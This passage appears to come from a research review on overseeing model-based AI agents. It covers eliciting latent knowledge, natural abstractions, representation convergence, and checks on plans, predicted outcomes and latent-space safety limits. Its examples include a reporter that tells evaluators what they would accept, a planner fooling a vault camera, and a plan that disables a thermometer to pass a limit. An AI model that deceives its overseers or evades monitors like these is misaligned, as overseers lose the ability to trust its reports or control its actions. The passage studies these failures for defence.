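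Suppose people label 10,000 scenes and get them all right. Both reporters then match every label, so the training data doesn't favour either. If people mislabel 50 of the scenes, training will favour the human simulator, which makes the same 50 mistakes. Once the planner finds a trick that people cannot detect, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues try to repair this method and look for a way in which each repair could fail:

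- A person who operates the vault could stage thefts that fool other people, and then supply the right answers. A reporter could pass this test by reasoning as well as possible with human concepts, and still miss a trick that depends on physics nobody knows.
- AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. But this might take much more computation than training the vault's model did.
- People could adopt whatever model predicts best. That model might have no variable for a diamond, so they would no longer know how to answer the question.
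- Training could penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the vault's model is large and strange enough, translating it could be more complicated still.

They reject any method that fails in one conceivable case, so their argument does not show that reporters usually turn out to be human simulators. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) later proved that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. In one example, an agent reads weather reports and answers questions about sunshine, which its developers cannot observe. Feedback alone may not distinguish an agent that gives its best guess from one that gives the answer its evaluators would accept, and both can be fully capable.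 Like the earlier argument, the theorem does not establish how likely the second kind of agent is. It also does not cover methods that look inside the agent.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* offers some encouraging evidence from models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. But the researchers had planted these errors, and people could check the answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes another approach, in which developers tell a language model during training how good its evaluator is, then prompt it in use to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This works only if the model generalises correctly to an evaluator it has never had.

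### The case for shared concepts

Translation would be much easier if different minds tended to form the same concepts. Wentworth has also argued that they do, and calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that most human concepts summarise whatever information about one part of the world matters far away from it, and that many kinds of mind arrive at roughly the same summaries. Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair moves, because the effects of the hairs disappear in noise before they reach the mouse. Any other animal nearby would have the same reason to track the cat's position.

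Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that a translation must exist under certain conditions. In their setup, Alice and Bob have different models that make the same predictions about two observations. Each model has a latent variable, and once its value is known, neither observation gives further information about the other. Alice's variable is a natural latent if she could also work out its value from either observation alone. For example, temperature is a natural latent when the observations are two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium.

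If Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's variable always determines it. Anything that can be learned from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone is information they share, and all shared information passes through Bob's variable. The condition is also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if X₁ and X₂ each determine hers.

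The SmartVault shows how this guarantee can fail. Let X₁ be the camera's picture and X₂ the reading of a scale under the diamond. Normally each shows whether the diamond is there, but the picture no longer does after someone tampers with the camera. An approximate version of the theorem allows a little uncertainty on average, so "the diamond is there" could meet its condition if tampering is rare. All the translation errors could still occur in the cases of tampering.

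The theorem also assumes that the two models agree about the observations. Many of the learned models in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's tests would not meet that condition after 30 steps. The theorem proves that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist, and *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says that work on them still has too few precisely worked examples.

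Concepts also depend on what an agent can sense. *Abstractions are not Natural* compares two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first is likely to form a concept of blue. This is a problem for an overseer who wants to ask the second system about blue, even though a defender of the hypothesis can reply that the system never received the information.

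### Do different networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks' internal representations converge on a shared model of reality as the networks become more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but finds no agreement about what the networks are converging on.

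Some of that evidence came from measures that favour large networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Many similarity scores rise with the number of values in each representation, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best match. Comparing two 12-layer networks this way gives 144 chances of a lucky match, and comparing two 48-layer networks gives 2,304.

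To correct for this, they shuffled the inputs so that the two networks' representations no longer corresponded, and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared. The same inputs still tended to be close neighbours in both networks, but the distances between those neighbours did not tend to match.

This dispute is still open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend, so the networks may still be converging overall. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on a measure of overall similarity), so much of the similarity must come from the networks' shared design. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis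 Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that two representations can match on one set of inputs and differ on others, and an overseer would care most about unusual inputs.

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained versions of DINO-WM, a learned model of the kind that agents plan with, on five simulated tasks. Each version used a different ready-made image encoder, but the predictor of the next latent state always had the same design. The predictor's internal states came to share more neighbours with those of a reference model, which used DINOv2, when the encoder was SigLIP or MAE, but stayed very different when it was ResNet.

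They also joined the first half of one predictor to the second half of another and trained small networks to translate between the two halves. The table shows how often planning succeeded with the joined models on two navigation tasks.

| First half | Second half | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
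| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The complete MAE model succeeded on Wall more than half the time, so Li and colleagues' suggestion that it lacked information needed for planning there cannot be the whole explanation. The translation must have lost some of the information the model had. The same pairs of models worked well on PointMaze, so a successful translation on one task is weak evidence that translation will work on another.

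### Reading a plan before the agent acts

An overseer could read an agent's plan and stop the agent if the plan looks dangerous. This check fails if the planner's actions do not mean what they seem to mean. "East" in the folded grid sometimes meant north, and one internal step of a predictron could cover several real moves. The check also fails if the rest of the network does not follow the plan, as when Leela found a winning sacrifice and then played a quiet move.

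The overseer can check for both faults by writing down what the plan implies, letting the agent act somewhere safe, and counting how often the prediction is wrong. A stronger test is to change the plan and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent passed this test in most cases. The test has to include unusual situations, because a code can stand for different actions in different states.

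Designers can make plans easier to read by having the planner use real actions, one at a time. However, a plan of a given length may then cover fewer decisions, as with Thinker in Q*Bert. Nikulin and colleagues found that a connection to real actions can help models that learn from video.

People can't always follow plans made of real actions either. Christiano and colleagues expect many of the SmartVault's action sequences to be too complicated for people to understand. Reading plans is most promising when they are short and made of familiar actions, like the routes in Sokoban.

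### Checking predicted outcomes

When a plan is too complicated to follow, people may still be able to judge the outcome the model predicts for it. This check fails when a false transition leads the model to predict an acceptable outcome and the real one would be bad. Model exploitation makes such errors more likely in the plans the planner chooses than in random ones, so an audit of random plans could find few bad predictions even if the planner almost always chose a plan the model overrated.

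The audit should therefore use plans that the planner has chosen. The overseer can run them in a simulator or a safe test area and compare the results with the world model's predictions, for example by measuring latent rollout consistency. The most dangerous plans can't be checked this way if there is no safe way to test them.

Comparing predictions with results does not help if the prediction leaves out what people care about. The SmartVault's model could predict every pixel of the video correctly even if the diamond were gone. To find this fault, the overseer needs a source of truth that the reporter's training did not use, such as a hidden sensor or a theft staged by someone who knows what happened. A reporter that misses staged thefts is unsafe, but even one that catches them all may still miss a trick that no person would think of.

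Training a model to predict more of the task has mixed effects on how well the agent performs. It helped EfficientZero, which had little experience to learn from, but led to worse plans in Grimm and colleagues' small models. Understanding the predictions may be the greater difficulty. Christiano and colleagues worry that explaining everything a model has learned could take more computation than training it, and a developer facing competition might not pay for that.

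### Writing a goal or a limit into the latent state

The most direct way to control an agent would be to define a goal or a forbidden region in its own latent space. DINO-WM and LeWM already do this for goals by searching for a plan that ends close to the latent state of a goal image.

A planner that relies on distances in the latent space can go wrong if they do not match distances in the task, as Wang, Zuo and colleagues found with LeWM. Research on convergence gives little reassurance, because Gröger and colleagues found that different networks' representations match in which items are neighbours but not in the distances between items. An overseer may also struggle to infer an existing goal from the model's rewards, because they may be shaped rewards.

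A model can represent the same situation differently in imagined states than in states encoded from observations, as de Vries and colleagues saw in MuZero. A safety limit based on the encoded states can therefore fail during planning. Suppose that whenever a robot's motor overheats, the first number in the encoded state is above 5, so an engineer forbids any plan that takes that number above 5. If the model's rollouts represent an overheated motor with a first number of 2 and a high second number, the planner can select a plan that overheats the motor without breaking the rule.

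To check for this, the engineer can take recorded episodes in which the motor overheated, give the model only the first observation and the actions, and see whether the imagined states cross the limit. If the encoder gives hot and cold motors the same latent state, no limit can separate them, and a probe for temperature will fail. The engineer has to repeat these checks whenever the model is retrained, because the same latent values may then mean something else, which is a small version of de Blanc's ontological crisis.

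A consistency loss brings the two codes closer but can make value predictions less accurate. Freezing the encoder, as DINO-WM does, keeps the meaning of encoded states fixed while the predictor learns, but the encoder then cannot adapt to the task. In Li and colleagues' experiments, planning on PushT succeeded 90% of the time with the small DINOv2 encoder and 26% with ResNet.

The engineer could also set the limit on the reading of a thermometer in the motor. Retraining would not change what that limit means, but a plan that overheated the motor and disabled the thermometer would satisfy it.
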